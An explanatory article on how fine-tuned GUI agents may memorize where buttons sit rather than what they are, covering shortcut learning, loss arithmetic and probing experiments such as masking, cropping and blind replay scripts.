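# Layout memorization in fine-tuned GUI agents, and training on randomized interfaces as a remedy

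## What is a GUI agent, and what would it mean for it to memorize a layout?

A GUI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by reading a graphical user interface (GUI), with its windows, buttons and menus, and by clicking, typing or scrolling in it. Developers fine-tune many such agents, taking a model that already handles text and images and training it further on recordings of people or stronger models doing tasks. A recording usually shows each button in one place, so an agent trained on it may memorize where the Save button usually sits without learning what a Save button is. That agent would go wrong when a designer moved the button. One proposed remedy, interface randomization, is to train the agent on many altered versions of an interface while keeping the task the same. Most of the direct evidence on the problem and the remedy comes from open models with about 4 to 14 billion parameters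 (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights), which are much weaker than the leading commercial systems.

### From screen to click

At every step an instruction and a screen go in and one action comes out. The software responds, the screen changes, and the agent starts again from the new screen. Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of the field, write the choice of action as

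$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, $o_t$ is what the agent receives of the screen at step $t$, $m_t$ is whatever it has kept from earlier steps, and $a_t$ is the action. The policy $\pi$ is the trained model, seen as a rule that gives every possible action a probability. Under this formula, a policy can respond to the goal and almost ignore $o_t$, and it can still be very successful if the screen never changes.

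Some agents receive a screenshot, which is only pixels. Others receive the HTML, the source code from which a browser draws a page, or the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the elements on a screen that exists mainly for programs that read interfaces aloud to blind users. According to *Tactile* (2026), an entry in the tree may give an element's role (button, text field), name, state (enabled, selected), place in the hierarchy, supported actions and geometry. Most of these fields describe what the element is, and only the geometry describes where it appears on the screen. Many programs fill in the tree badly. *The Impact of Element Ordering on LM Agent Performance* (Chi, Talwalkar and Donahue, 2024) gives the example of Godot, a popular program for making games, whose tree contains only the exit, minimize and full-screen buttons. An agent therefore needs the pixels to work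 in Godot.

Agents also differ in how they name a target. The agent in *SCALECUA* (2026) gives coordinates on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, which software rescales to a screen of 1,280 by 800 pixels, so (500, 500) becomes the pixel (640, 400). A coarser method divides the screen into bins. In *B-MoCA*, a benchmark for phone agents, Lee, Min and colleagues (2024) trained one agent that chose among 385 outputs, of which 378 were taps on fixed cells in a 14 by 27 grid and the rest were swipes and navigation buttons. Other agents in the same benchmark read a text list of numbered elements and answer with something like tap(7). An agent that answers with coordinates or bins can repeat a memorized position whatever the screen shows. An agent that answers with element numbers doesn't output a position, but it can still memorize which number to give.

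The format alone can change results substantially. In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the same 2,910 short web tasks in several formats. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of them when given a screenshot, an accessibility tree and element numbers, but only 48.9% when it had the screenshot alone and had to answer in coordinates. The larger GPT-5.4 did slightly better with the screenshot alone (83.8% against 81.5%). A missed click in the screenshot-only format may therefore come from poor aim rather than memorization, so a fair test for memorization has to keep the format fixed while changing the layout.

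### Grounding and the ways of training it

Finding the element that an instruction refers to is called grounding. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tests it by giving a model one screenshot and one instruction. The model returns a point, which counts as a hit if it falls inside the rectangle around the target. Real tasks require several such steps, so the chance of at least one error grows. Guan and colleagues calculate that five critical interactions, each 80% reliable and independent of the others, all succeed only about 33% of the time.

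*Agent-ScanKit* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training as three stages: further pre-training on interface material, supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of screens with the correct action for each one. Lee and colleagues used 210 demonstrations by human experts. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the other common source, a strong teacher model whose actions on the tasks become training data. SFT adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the recorded action when it receives the recorded screen. Researchers also call this behaviour cloning or imitation. The training favours any match with the recording, however the model arrives at it.

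In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries actions itself and receives a reward for those that succeed. The reward can come only at the end of a task or with each click, as in the training of GTA1-7B, one of the three models that Wang and colleagues tested. Ishmam and Marino (2026) point out in *TimeWarp* that the best RL methods for web agents begin with behaviour cloning, so an RL agent has normally learned by imitation first and may keep habits from that phase.

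LoRA works for either kind of training. It freezes the model's existing weights and learns small corrections to some of its weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose width, called the rank, sets how many new numbers there are to train. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, a rank of 8 meant training about three million numbers, equal to 0.042% of the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. Training so few numbers saves money and limits how far the model can change.

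### A Save button moves

Layout memorization means choosing an action from a remembered position or arrangement, so that the action goes wrong when the element moves. Suppose two agents train on demonstrations in a text editor whose Save button is at the top right, at (940, 50) on the 1,000-by-1,000 grid. The first learns to associate saving with that point. The second learns to find the element whose label or icon means "save" and click its centre. Both agents give the same answer and score 100% on this screen, so more trials on it would not distinguish them.

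Then a redesign moves Save to the bottom left, at (60, 950), and leaves the old corner empty. The first agent still clicks (940, 50) and nothing happens, while the second clicks (60, 950) and saves the file. If the redesign had put Delete in the old corner, the first agent would have clicked it.

Wang and colleagues make this criticism of standard grounding benchmarks, which show each screenshot once and unchanged, so a model that has memorized where elements tend to appear looks the same as one that understands the layout. Gu and colleagues make it of agents that call tools by name, which may memorize the wording of a command. When Wang and colleagues shrank web pages to 70% of their size, they saw models click on whatever now occupied the target's old spot. They describe individual failures among three related 7-billion-parameter models, which is enough to show that the error occurs but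 provides little evidence of how often.

A test of layout memorization has to move interface elements, because an agent that relies on position can still succeed when a redesign leaves them in place. *Continual GUI Agents* (2026) lists dark mode, a change of language and layout shifts from app updates among the changes that real software goes through. Dark mode leaves the Save button where it was, and a switch from English to German mostly does too. After the language switch, an agent that relies on position might even do better than one that reads the button's label.

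It also has to rule out causes of a miss that don't require any memory of a layout. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) studies one of them. An agent must click Continue on a form, but while it deliberates, a banner appears above the button and pushes it down, so the click lands on the banner. The agent aimed at a position that was correct in its screenshot but out of date by the time it acted. In control trials, the banner appears 14 seconds after the page does, which is later than the agent typically responds, so a miss means that the agent failed to locate the button in the first place. Over-literal reading can also cause misses. Wang and colleagues found models clicking the label "First Name" instead of the input field below it.

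### What exactly the agent might have stored

"It memorized the layout" can mean at least four different things, and an agent might be guilty of one and innocent of the rest.

The simplest thing an agent can memorize is the target's absolute coordinates, such as (940, 50) in the example. Cheng and colleagues test for this by painting over the target and checking whether the agent still clicks where it was. If it does, it can't have recognized the target, although it may have used the surrounding page to choose where to click.

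An agent that reads a numbered list could instead have memorized the order of elements, so that it answers 3 whenever it needs Save because Save was item 3 in training. In the best-known result on element order, Chi and colleagues took easy web tasks that an existing agent had already managed and shuffled the list of elements the agent received. Success fell from 74% to 44% with GPT-4V and from 64% to 37% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. For Gemini, that was about as bad as deleting all the visible text from the list, which left 35%. But these were general models working from a prompt, and nobody had fine-tuned them on those pages. They depended on order because it carries information (neighbours in the list tend to belong together on the page), and shuffling destroys that information for any model. The experiment therefore shows that the models relied on order, but not that they had memorized anything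 in training.

The third possibility is that the agent memorizes the structure of the page's text description. In the HTML, Save might be the second button inside a toolbar inside a header, and an agent could learn that path. It would then survive some redesigns that defeat the coordinate memorizer, because a style sheet can move a button across the screen without changing the HTML. But developers can also rebuild a page's code without changing its appearance, which could defeat this agent and leave the coordinate memorizer unaffected. Ishmam and Marino built six versions of a wiki, a news site and a shop, modelled on different eras of web design, with the same tasks and data. They found that text-based agents become brittle when fine-tuned on a single version; the open models they trained include Qwen-3 4B and Llama-3.1 8B. The versions also differ in workflow, such as how search behaves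 and whether advertisements pop up, so the brittleness can't all be attributed to the HTML structure.

Last, an agent could have stored a sequence of steps, such as clicking a particular spot, typing certain text and pressing Enter. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) built the extreme case, a script of about one megabyte that repeats a leading model's successful actions and receives no screen input. On OSWorld, a standard benchmark of desktop tasks, the script scored 71.1% and the model it copied scored 70.6%. On the phone benchmark MobileWorld, the script scored 41.5% and the model 32.7%.

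The reason is simple arithmetic. If every attempt starts from an identical state and the software is deterministic, a recording that worked once works always. Suppose the model solves a task with probability $p$ and the script's makers let it try $k$ times. They obtain a usable recording with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

which for $p = 0.3$ and $k = 5$ is already 83%. On DigiWorld, the authors' own benchmark, which varies data, visual theme and starting state, the script managed 6.9% and the model 45.7%. None of this proves that the model had memorized anything, since the script is a separate program. It does mean that a high score on a fixed benchmark is weak evidence against memorization. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) draws a practical conclusion from the same fragility: because replayed clicks break whenever a page shifts, it has agents imitate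 skills written out in ordinary language.

### When an expectation about position is useful

Agents should have some expectations about position. Cheng and colleagues give "confirm buttons usually appear at the bottom-right" as an example of what they call a positional prior, a learned expectation of where a kind of element usually sits. People have many of these, and designers rely on them. In *Jakob’s Law of the Internet User Experience*, the usability expert Nielsen tells designers to put the search box at the top of the page, preferably to the right, because millions of other sites do. People's priors also change as the web changes. In the study *Is It Still Where I Expect It?*, 841 people sketched a typical online shop, news site and company page. They expected the logo, main content and navigation in the same places as participants in an earlier study had, but they had come to expect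 some other elements in the footer.

Whether an agent has memorized a layout depends on how much weight it gives its prior when the screen contradicts it. Suppose the Save button was at the top right in 19 of every 20 training screens, so the agent starts with odds of 19 to 1 for that corner. It then sees a screen with a button marked "Save" at the bottom left and nothing at the top right. If such a screen is a thousand times likelier when Save really is at the bottom left, the odds should become 1,000 to 19, or about 53 to 1, in favour of the new place. An agent that has memorized the layout acts as though the screen carried no evidence, so its odds stay at 19 to 1 for the empty corner.

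Some of the older sites that Ishmam and Marino recreated have their search box at the bottom of the page, which conflicts with the modern arrangement of putting it at the top. An agent with a sensible prior might check the top first, find no box there and use the one below, but an agent that has memorized the modern arrangement clicks near the top anyway.

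## Why can training on recorded demonstrations teach positions instead of meanings?

If an element never moves in the demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't require a model to learn what the element is, because memorizing its position works equally well.

### Two rules with the same loss

SFT scores a model by its cross-entropy loss, which training tries to make as small as possible. Leaving out the agent's memory of earlier steps, the loss over $N$ recorded steps is

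$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \pi_\theta(a_i \mid g_i, o_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $g_i$ for the goal, $o_i$ for the screen and $a_i$ for the recorded action. A step adds nothing to the loss if the model gave the recorded action a probability of 1, and it adds more as that probability falls. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural.

In the Save button example, the first agent follows a position rule (click the remembered point) and the second follows a meaning rule (find the element that means "save"). If each rule puts all its probability on its answer, both have a loss of 0, and a million more recordings of the same editor wouldn't change that. The rules disagree only about screens where Save is somewhere else, and the data contains no such screens, so it can't distinguish the two rules.

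Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, put the point in terms of weights. They built training images in which colour and shape always change together, so either one predicts the label perfectly. Let $\Theta_{\text{train}}$ be the set of all weight settings that have zero loss on those images, and let $\Theta_{\text{colour}}$ and $\Theta_{\text{shape}}$ be the settings that classify every possible image by colour or by shape. Then

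$$\Theta_{\text{colour}} \subset \Theta_{\text{train}}, \qquad \Theta_{\text{shape}} \subset \Theta_{\text{train}}, \qquad \Theta_{\text{colour}} \cap \Theta_{\text{shape}} = \varnothing$$

A training run that reaches zero loss has ended somewhere in $\Theta_{\text{train}}$, but we can't tell where from the loss. We can only find out by testing the model on images with new combinations of colour and shape. The same is true of the Save button, with position in place of colour and meaning in place of shape.

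A model that memorizes positions still needs the instruction to choose among the targets on a screen. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping*, trained their models on a dataset with about 8 million labelled elements on 775,000 screenshots, or roughly ten per screenshot. A model that always clicked the same point would get most of them wrong. However, a model could memorize something like a lookup table that maps an application and an instruction to a position.

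### What a position rule loses when the button sometimes moves

Most real data has some variation, and a small calculation shows how much that costs the position rule. The numbers are an illustration and not a measurement. Suppose a button can be in any of ten places, and a model has to predict the place without using the screen. Its best policy is to give each place a probability equal to that place's frequency $p_k$ in the recordings, which makes its loss

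$$L_{\text{position}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{10} p_k \ln p_k$$

If the button never moves, this is 0. If it is in its usual place 90% of the time and otherwise in one of the other nine at random, the loss is

$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 \;-\; 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{9} \;\approx\; 0.095 + 0.450 \;=\; 0.545$$

If all ten places are equally likely, it is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. A meaning rule can reach 0 in every case because it gets the place from the screen.

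| Share of screens with the button in its usual place | Lowest loss of a position-only rule (nats) | Share of the 2.30 nats that the position rule removes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 99% | 0.078 | 97% |
| 90% | 0.545 | 76% |
| 50% | 1.79 | 22% |
| 10% (all places equal) | 2.30 | 0% |

The last column matters most for training. A model that begins with equal probabilities for the ten places has a loss of 2.30. In the 90% case, it can remove about three quarters of that by learning the usual place and nothing about what the button looks like. Recognizing the button can remove only the remaining 0.545, and in the 99% case only 0.078. Rare variation therefore does little to discourage the shortcut. A large model might even remove the remainder without learning the meaning, by memorizing the few exceptional screens.

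Experiments outside GUI agents have found different amounts of variation to be enough. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, studied models that answer a question by selecting words from a passage. They trained the language model BERT on 5,000 questions at a time and varied how many had their answer outside the first sentence. BERT did equally well on questions with answers inside and outside the first sentence only when 70% of the training answers lay outside it.

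In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, and the agents learned to run there and mostly ignored coins placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. But in a maze game that Langosco and colleagues also tried, with cheese in the upper right corner, agents kept using location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region. These agents learned from rewards, not demonstrations, and CoinRun generates its levels automatically, so 2% of them can still include many different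 positions. For a developer with a few hundred recordings of one program, 2% may not be enough.

### Why position may be the easier cue

Training can favour one rule over another even when both have the same loss. Researchers have repeatedly found that neural networks rely on whichever cue is easier to extract. When that cue works on the training data but fails elsewhere, this is called shortcut learning. Scimeca and colleagues trained three types of network on images in which colour, scale, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. All three relied mainly on colour, and two of them did no better than chance when tested on any other cue. The researchers suggest that far more weight settings implement a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple one.

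A network can rely on an easy cue even when another cue is more reliable. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each gave evidence about the label. When the circle was much larger, the image classifier ResNet-18 relied on it too heavily, even though the square was more reliable. According to *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), networks favour the cue that is easiest to decode before any training and suppress cues that they don't use. However, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) shows that networks can be steered towards other cues by changing their activation functions, the simple functions applied inside each layer.

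Several features of GUI training probably make position a highly available cue. Demonstrations often come from a few applications, each showing the same few screens repeatedly. More recordings of those screens don't help, which fits the warning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that adding data rarely removes the opportunity for a shortcut. Design conventions also make layouts similar across applications. *ScreenHaystack* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that menus, toolbars, navigation panels and dialog buttons occupy some parts of the screen far more often than others. Even a varied collection of applications may therefore look more like the 90% row of the table than the bottom row.

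The output format may add to this. Many agents write a click as text, such as "x=0.125, y=0.23", one token (a short piece of text) at a time. *GUI-Actor* (2025) criticizes this format because the loss compares the model's tokens with the correct tokens, and nothing directly connects the answer to the part of the image that contains the target. Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain that the model has to work out by itself how to turn its internal encoding of an image region into digits. A meaning rule requires the model to find the element and convert its location to digits, while a position rule lets it skip both steps. If Save never moves, the correct answer to "save the file" is always the same string of text, and language models are good at completing familiar strings.

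*GUI-Actor* trains a model to mark regions of the image instead of writing coordinates, and compares it with two coordinate-writing models. All three were trained from the same base model, Qwen2-VL-7B, on about a million screenshots. On ScreenSpot, a test with ordinary screens, the region-marking model scored 88.3% and the better coordinate-writing model 85.1%. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which has larger screens and professional software, the scores were 40.7% and 15.6%. The coordinate-writing models' accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro also peaked early in training and then declined steadily, as one would expect if they were learning something specific to the training screens. But ScreenSpot-Pro differs in resolution and type of software as well as layout, so the gap can't be attributed to memorized layouts alone.

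There is good experimental evidence that networks tend to use the easier cue, but it is an inference that position is the easier cue for a GUI agent. Hermann and colleagues' result about size suggests that a whole window is easier to recognize than one small icon in it, so "this is the editor, click the top right" might be easier to learn than "find the disk icon". But many buttons are labeled with their names, and matching the word "Save" in the instruction to the word "Save" on the screen may be easier still.

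The closest measurement on GUI models comes from Li and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B and the smaller Phi-3.5-Vision to click an icon that always looked the same, leaving out examples where it appeared in certain regions, then tested the models over the whole screen. With a range of horizontal positions missing, Qwen scored 94.4% and Phi 76.9%, and a missing range of vertical positions had a similar effect. When examples were removed by both coordinates, leaving a gap in one area of the screen, Qwen fell to 77.4% and Phi to 53.9%. A model that had learned only what the icon looks like should have been able to click it anywhere. However, the models may have recognized the icon but failed to write coordinates they had never practised. The experiment therefore shows that target positions in the fine-tuning data affect where a model can click, but not that the model returns to a remembered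 position.

### Does pretraining already solve the problem?

One objection is that the base model may already choose buttons by meaning when fine-tuning begins. It has usually seen huge numbers of images, including many screens with Save buttons in different places, and a rule based on position would have done badly on that data.

The mathematics of the loss makes this objection stronger. Before choosing an action, the model gives each possible action $k$ a raw score $z_k$, which it converts into a probability $\pi_k$. One recorded step changes the scores in proportion to

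$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \pi_k - y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the recorded action and 0 for all others. If the model already gives the recorded click a probability of 0.99, the push on that click's score is only 0.01 in size. A model that starts out right and confident hardly changes, so it has little occasion to swap its rule for a worse one.

*GUI-Actor* froze all of Qwen2-VL-7B's weights and trained only a new output component with 103 million parameters. Accuracy on ScreenSpot rose from 55.3% to 73.5%. The paper concludes that the base model already understood the screens, and that training a model to write coordinates may teach it mostly the conversion to coordinates and little about what the elements mean.

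This conclusion also limits the objection, because if fine-tuning mainly teaches the conversion to coordinates, the model could learn a position rule at that step. A model that already recognizes a Save button can still start fine-tuning with a high loss because it hasn't learned to express the location in the required form. Memorizing coordinates would reduce that loss as well as learning a proper conversion would. The SFT loss also has no term for preserving old abilities. *Continual GUI Agents* criticizes cross-entropy for this, arguing that it fits the model to the current task's answers and can move it arbitrarily far from its earlier abilities.

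A pretrained model can still learn positions instead of meanings when it is fine-tuned. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, which had already learned from a large amount of text, on questions whose answers were all in the first sentence of the passage. Like a GUI agent, the model had to answer with positions, in this case those of the answer's first and last words. On new questions whose answers were also in the first sentence, it scored 85.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. When the answer was in a later sentence, it scored 12.1. Shuffling the sentences in the training passages raised its score on the full test set from 37.5 to 81.9.

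Ko and colleagues also showed that the reward for guessing the position was responsible. During training, they combined BERT's predictions with fixed predictions based only on how often answers occurred in each sentence, which is the position-only rule of the ten-place example. The fixed predictions already accounted for position, so BERT could lower the loss further only by reading the passage. Trained this way on the same biased questions and tested without the fixed predictions, BERT scored 79.8 on later sentences, up from 12.1. Training also had to adjust how strongly the fixed predictions influenced the result, since simply combining the two sets of predictions gave a score of only 18.7.

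Moving an object in a robot task is a closer parallel to moving a button. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, with 50 human demonstrations per task. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three extensively pretrained models that had been fine-tuned on such demonstrations: OpenVLA, pi0 and pi0.5. All three succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks. When the researchers moved an object, the arm reached for its old position, and when they removed the object, the arm still tried to grasp it there. OpenVLA and pi0 failed completely once the object had moved more than 0.2 units, while pi0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4. The more varied data in pi0.5's earlier training seems to have reduced its reliance on memorized positions without eliminating it.

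Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, attribute memorization to demonstrations that show each task in almost the same layout and so tie an object's identity to its position. They conclude that on this test "pre-trained knowledge did not prevent memorization". They trained their own model, which has only 0.21 billion parameters, on scenes in which they had moved and rotated every object. It succeeded in 51% to 94% of trials with moved objects on three of the four task groups, where no earlier model had exceeded 20%. But they also gave the model an explicit list of object positions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the varied scenes alone.

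Pretraining could be more useful to a GUI agent than to a robot, however, because a button often has its name printed on it and a robot's target rarely does. Shinoda and colleagues found something similar in text when they estimated how much information a model needs to learn each shortcut. On a standard set of questions, BERT needed less information to learn answer position than to learn to match words between question and passage (4.65 against 4.94 kilobits). RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but better pretraining, needed less for matching words (3.73 against 4.22), although on a second set of questions both models needed less for position. If GUI agents behave in the same way, memorized positions should be less of a problem for clearly labelled buttons than for unlabelled icons in specialist software that the base model has hardly seen.

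## How can one tell whether an agent knows the position or the element?

Clear labels may protect an agent from memorizing positions, but an ordinary benchmark can't show whether they do, because nothing on its screens moves. Researchers therefore hide, erase or move the target and record where the agent clicks. Each of these changes also affects something besides the target's position, which makes the results hard to interpret.

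### How far a script gets without looking

The one-megabyte script matched a leading model on OSWorld without receiving the screen, so a high score alone does not show that an agent uses what is on the screen. D'Oro and colleagues built the script by running the best-performing model on each benchmark and storing the clicks, taps and keystrokes from one successful attempt at each task it completed.

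| Benchmark | Source model | Source model's success | Script's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (phone, 96 of its 201 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (phone, varied) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script can outscore the model it was recorded from because it keeps the model's lucky successes and discards its failures. If $p$ is the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, the chance of obtaining a usable recording in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. On a fixed benchmark, the script's expected score is the average of this value over all tasks. This average is pass@k, a common measure of the share of tasks a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has a 90% chance on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, its average success rate is 50%, but its pass@5 is 70% and its pass@20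 is 94%. As $k$ grows, pass@k approaches 100% even though the model does not improve.

Reporting pass@k on a fixed benchmark therefore amounts to reporting the score of a blind script. Pass@k comes from code generation, where a user can test several programs and keep one that works, because a failed program doesn't change the problem. A GUI agent can't undo some of its failed attempts, such as sending the wrong email.

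On OSWorld, the script scored only half a point higher than its source. D'Oro and colleagues don't report $k$ for their tests. The gain could be small because $k$ was small, or because the model almost always solves or almost always fails each task.

DigiWorld's 15 phone apps can appear in more than 3.2 million configurations. The script succeeded only on simple navigation tasks, such as logging out, where the target stays in one place whatever else changes. Its 6.9% score is thus a rough estimate of how well an agent can do on DigiWorld using fixed positions alone.

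### Taking the target away

Cheng and colleagues examined single steps instead of whole tasks, using phone screens from three public datasets. They altered each screen in three ways:

- Masking covers the target with a black block of 50 pixels.
- Editing erases the target and fills the hole using the neighbouring pixels, so no block marks the place.
- Cropping keeps only the quarter of the screen that contains the target and enlarges it to full size. The target remains visible but usually ends up somewhere else.

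They summarize the effect of an alteration $P$ by its sensitivity,

$$\Delta_P = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(\pi(s,g)) - \mathrm{Acc}(\pi(P(s),g))\big]$$

where $s$ is the screen, $g$ is the goal, and $\mathrm{Acc}$ is 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. Each agent faced only steps that it had got right on the original screen, so the first term is always 1. The sensitivity is then simply the share of those steps that the agent gets wrong after the alteration.

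Low sensitivity to masking or editing is suspicious, because the agent still clicks where the target used to be. After cropping, low sensitivity is a good sign, because the target is still visible and the agent has found it in a new place.

Their other main measure, visual memory consistency (VMC), compares an agent's click with its own earlier click. If $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the click on the original screen and $\mathbf{p}'_i$ the click on the altered one, then

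$$\mathrm{VMC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\big(\lVert \mathbf{p}'_i-\mathbf{p}_i\rVert \le 50 \text{ pixels}\big)$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A VMC of 100% means that the agent never moved its click by more than 50 pixels. The table gives the results for six of the eleven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The last column is the sensitivity after cropping.

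| Model | VMC, target masked | VMC, target erased | VMC, screen cropped | Steps failed after cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguvis-7B | 99.5% | 97.2% | 0.65% | 47.0% |
| OS-Genesis-8B | 98.8% | 98.7% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| OS-Genesis-7B | 94.4% | 83.5% | 86.0% | 98.8% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 79.5% | 54.2% | 0.40% | 44.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60.6% | 64.7% | 0.77% | 56.6% |
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 45.3% | 39.1% | 0.72% | 40.5% |

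Even OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, which has the lowest VMC of the eleven models under masking, clicked almost the same point in 45.3% of cases after its target disappeared. Cheng and colleagues conclude that current agents rely heavily on spatial memory. I think the masking and editing results are weaker evidence for this than they look, but the cropping results are strong evidence that it is true of two of the models.

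### A gap in a familiar row

A phone app might have five evenly spaced icons along the bottom: Home, Search, Add, Messages and Profile. If a black square covers the Search icon, a person who has to tap Search will probably tap the square. That person may know the app, or may have noticed that the other four icons are present and Search is missing. Either way, tapping the square is sensible, and it would count towards a high VMC.

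With no screenshot and no instruction for the individual step, UI-TARS-7B-SFT got 15.1% of steps right. Adding a screenshot that showed the target's surroundings but masked the target raised this to 53.8%. Cheng and colleagues attribute the increase to "global visual memory", but a model that inferred the target's position from the elements around it would show the same increase.

The 15.1% is better evidence of remembered positions, because the model had no neighbours to go by. It chose the right type of action in 39.7% of cases, so about 38% of those actions were also correct in their details. A click counts as correct if it lands within 140 units of the target on a 1,000-by-1,000 grid. A circle of that radius covers only about 6% of the screen, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The model had evidently learned, at least roughly, where people tap.

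The black block could also mark where the target was. If that were the main reason for the repeated clicks, VMC should fall when editing removes the target without leaving a block. It fell for six of the eleven models and rose for the other five. GUI-R1-7B had the largest drop, from 79.5% to 54.2%, so the block may have mattered for that model. Because the block has a fixed size, it can also leave the ends of a wide button visible, perhaps with part of the label.

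The agents also had no action meaning "not found". They could click, scroll, type, press Enter, open an app, go back, go to the home screen, wait or declare the task complete. Cheng and colleagues count responses such as going back or waiting as signs that an agent noticed the problem. After masking, their share ranged from 0.02% for Aguvis-7B to 18.2% for AgentCPM-GUI-8B. But an agent told to click something may have no better option than the most likely place. In one example, GUI-R1-7B noticed that the target was covered and went to the search box instead, a reasonable workaround. A useful control would be to request an element that was never on the screen. If an agent confidently clicks somewhere in that case too, its click on a masked button is mostly evidence that it clicks whether or not it finds the target.

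The choice of test steps may also inflate some of the figures. With an instruction for each step on AndroidControl, one of the three datasets, OS-Genesis-8B hit 54.0% of its targets and OS-Atlas-Pro-7B hit 83.6%. If the weaker model succeeds mostly with buttons in predictable places, the steps it got right will mostly involve such buttons, which will raise its VMC. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Aguvis-7B hit 88.2% and still had the highest VMC.

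### What cropping adds

Cropping comes closer to the question because the target stays visible and moves. Take the Save button at (940, 50). The top-right quarter of the screen runs from 500 to 1,000 horizontally and from 0 to 500 vertically, and enlarging it doubles all distances. The button ends up at

$$\big(2(940-500),\; 2\cdot 50\big) = (880,\,100)$$

which is about 78 units from where it started. In general, an element moves by exactly its distance from the nearest corner of the screen. Something in the extreme corner hardly moves, whereas something near the middle moves a long way.

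After the crop moved the target, OS-Genesis-8B still clicked within 50 pixels of its old point in 95.6% of cases, and it failed 96.2% of the steps. The smaller OS-Genesis-7B did much the same. Both models clicked the old position even though the target was visible in a new one, which is layout memorization. A gap in a familiar row can't explain these clicks, because the crop leaves no gap and changes the whole arrangement.

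The other nine models almost never did this, with a VMC between 0.36% and 5.69% after cropping. The most striking was Aguvis-7B, which repeated 99.5% of its clicks after masking but only 0.65% after cropping. If it had simply stored coordinates, it would have clicked the same place both times, so it must have used the visible screen to choose its point. It may still have memorized the layout of particular apps, so that it recognized a row of icons and knew what belonged in the gap.

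These nine models failed between 36.5% and 62.0% of the steps after cropping. Some of those failures may have occurred because the models had memorized the layout and cropping changed it. But cropping also removes headings and neighbouring controls that help show what an icon does, and it enlarges everything to an unusual size, so a model could fail without having memorized the layout.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how much the models relied on the written instructions. On steps that required typing or opening an app, they replaced the correct instruction with "Click the Amazon APP". OS-Genesis-7B then failed 85.4% of the steps, while Aguvis-7B failed only 6.6%. OS-Genesis-7B therefore depended heavily on the words in this test, though it had hardly depended on the picture in the other. A model would behave this way if it had learned something like a lookup table from instructions to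 positions, although the two tests used different types of action.

### Had the agents met these screens before?

We can't say that an agent memorized a layout in training unless we know that the layout was in its training data. Agents did especially well on AndroidControl and AITZ, two of the datasets behind the visual tests, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that the agents had trained on similar data. But they didn't separate the test screens into familiar and unfamiliar ones. A repeated click could come from memory of a screen only if the agent had seen that screen in training. Otherwise, it would have to come from a general expectation about phone apps.

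Results on other kinds of software offer an indirect check. With step instructions, OS-Genesis-7B hit 68.9% of targets on AndroidControl but only 12.8% on OmniAct-Desktop, a set of desktop screens. OS-Atlas-Pro-7B fell only from 83.6% to 80.6%. OS-Genesis-7B, which kept clicking its old points after cropping, thus also didn't transfer to new layouts, as the lookup-table explanation would predict. However, desktop screens differ from phone screens in shape and control size, and OS-Atlas-Pro-7B had additional pre-training on interface material that OS-Genesis-7B lacked. The larger OS-Genesis-8B hit no targets on OmniAct-Desktop, but this isn't evidence about layouts, because it chose the right type of action less than 1% of the time.

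A cleaner experiment would compare an agent with its own base model. Both would receive a screen from the fine-tuning data, with the target moved but still visible. If the fine-tuned agent clicked the target's old position more often than the base model, the difference would be an effect of fine-tuning and not of general design conventions, which the base model would also have learned.

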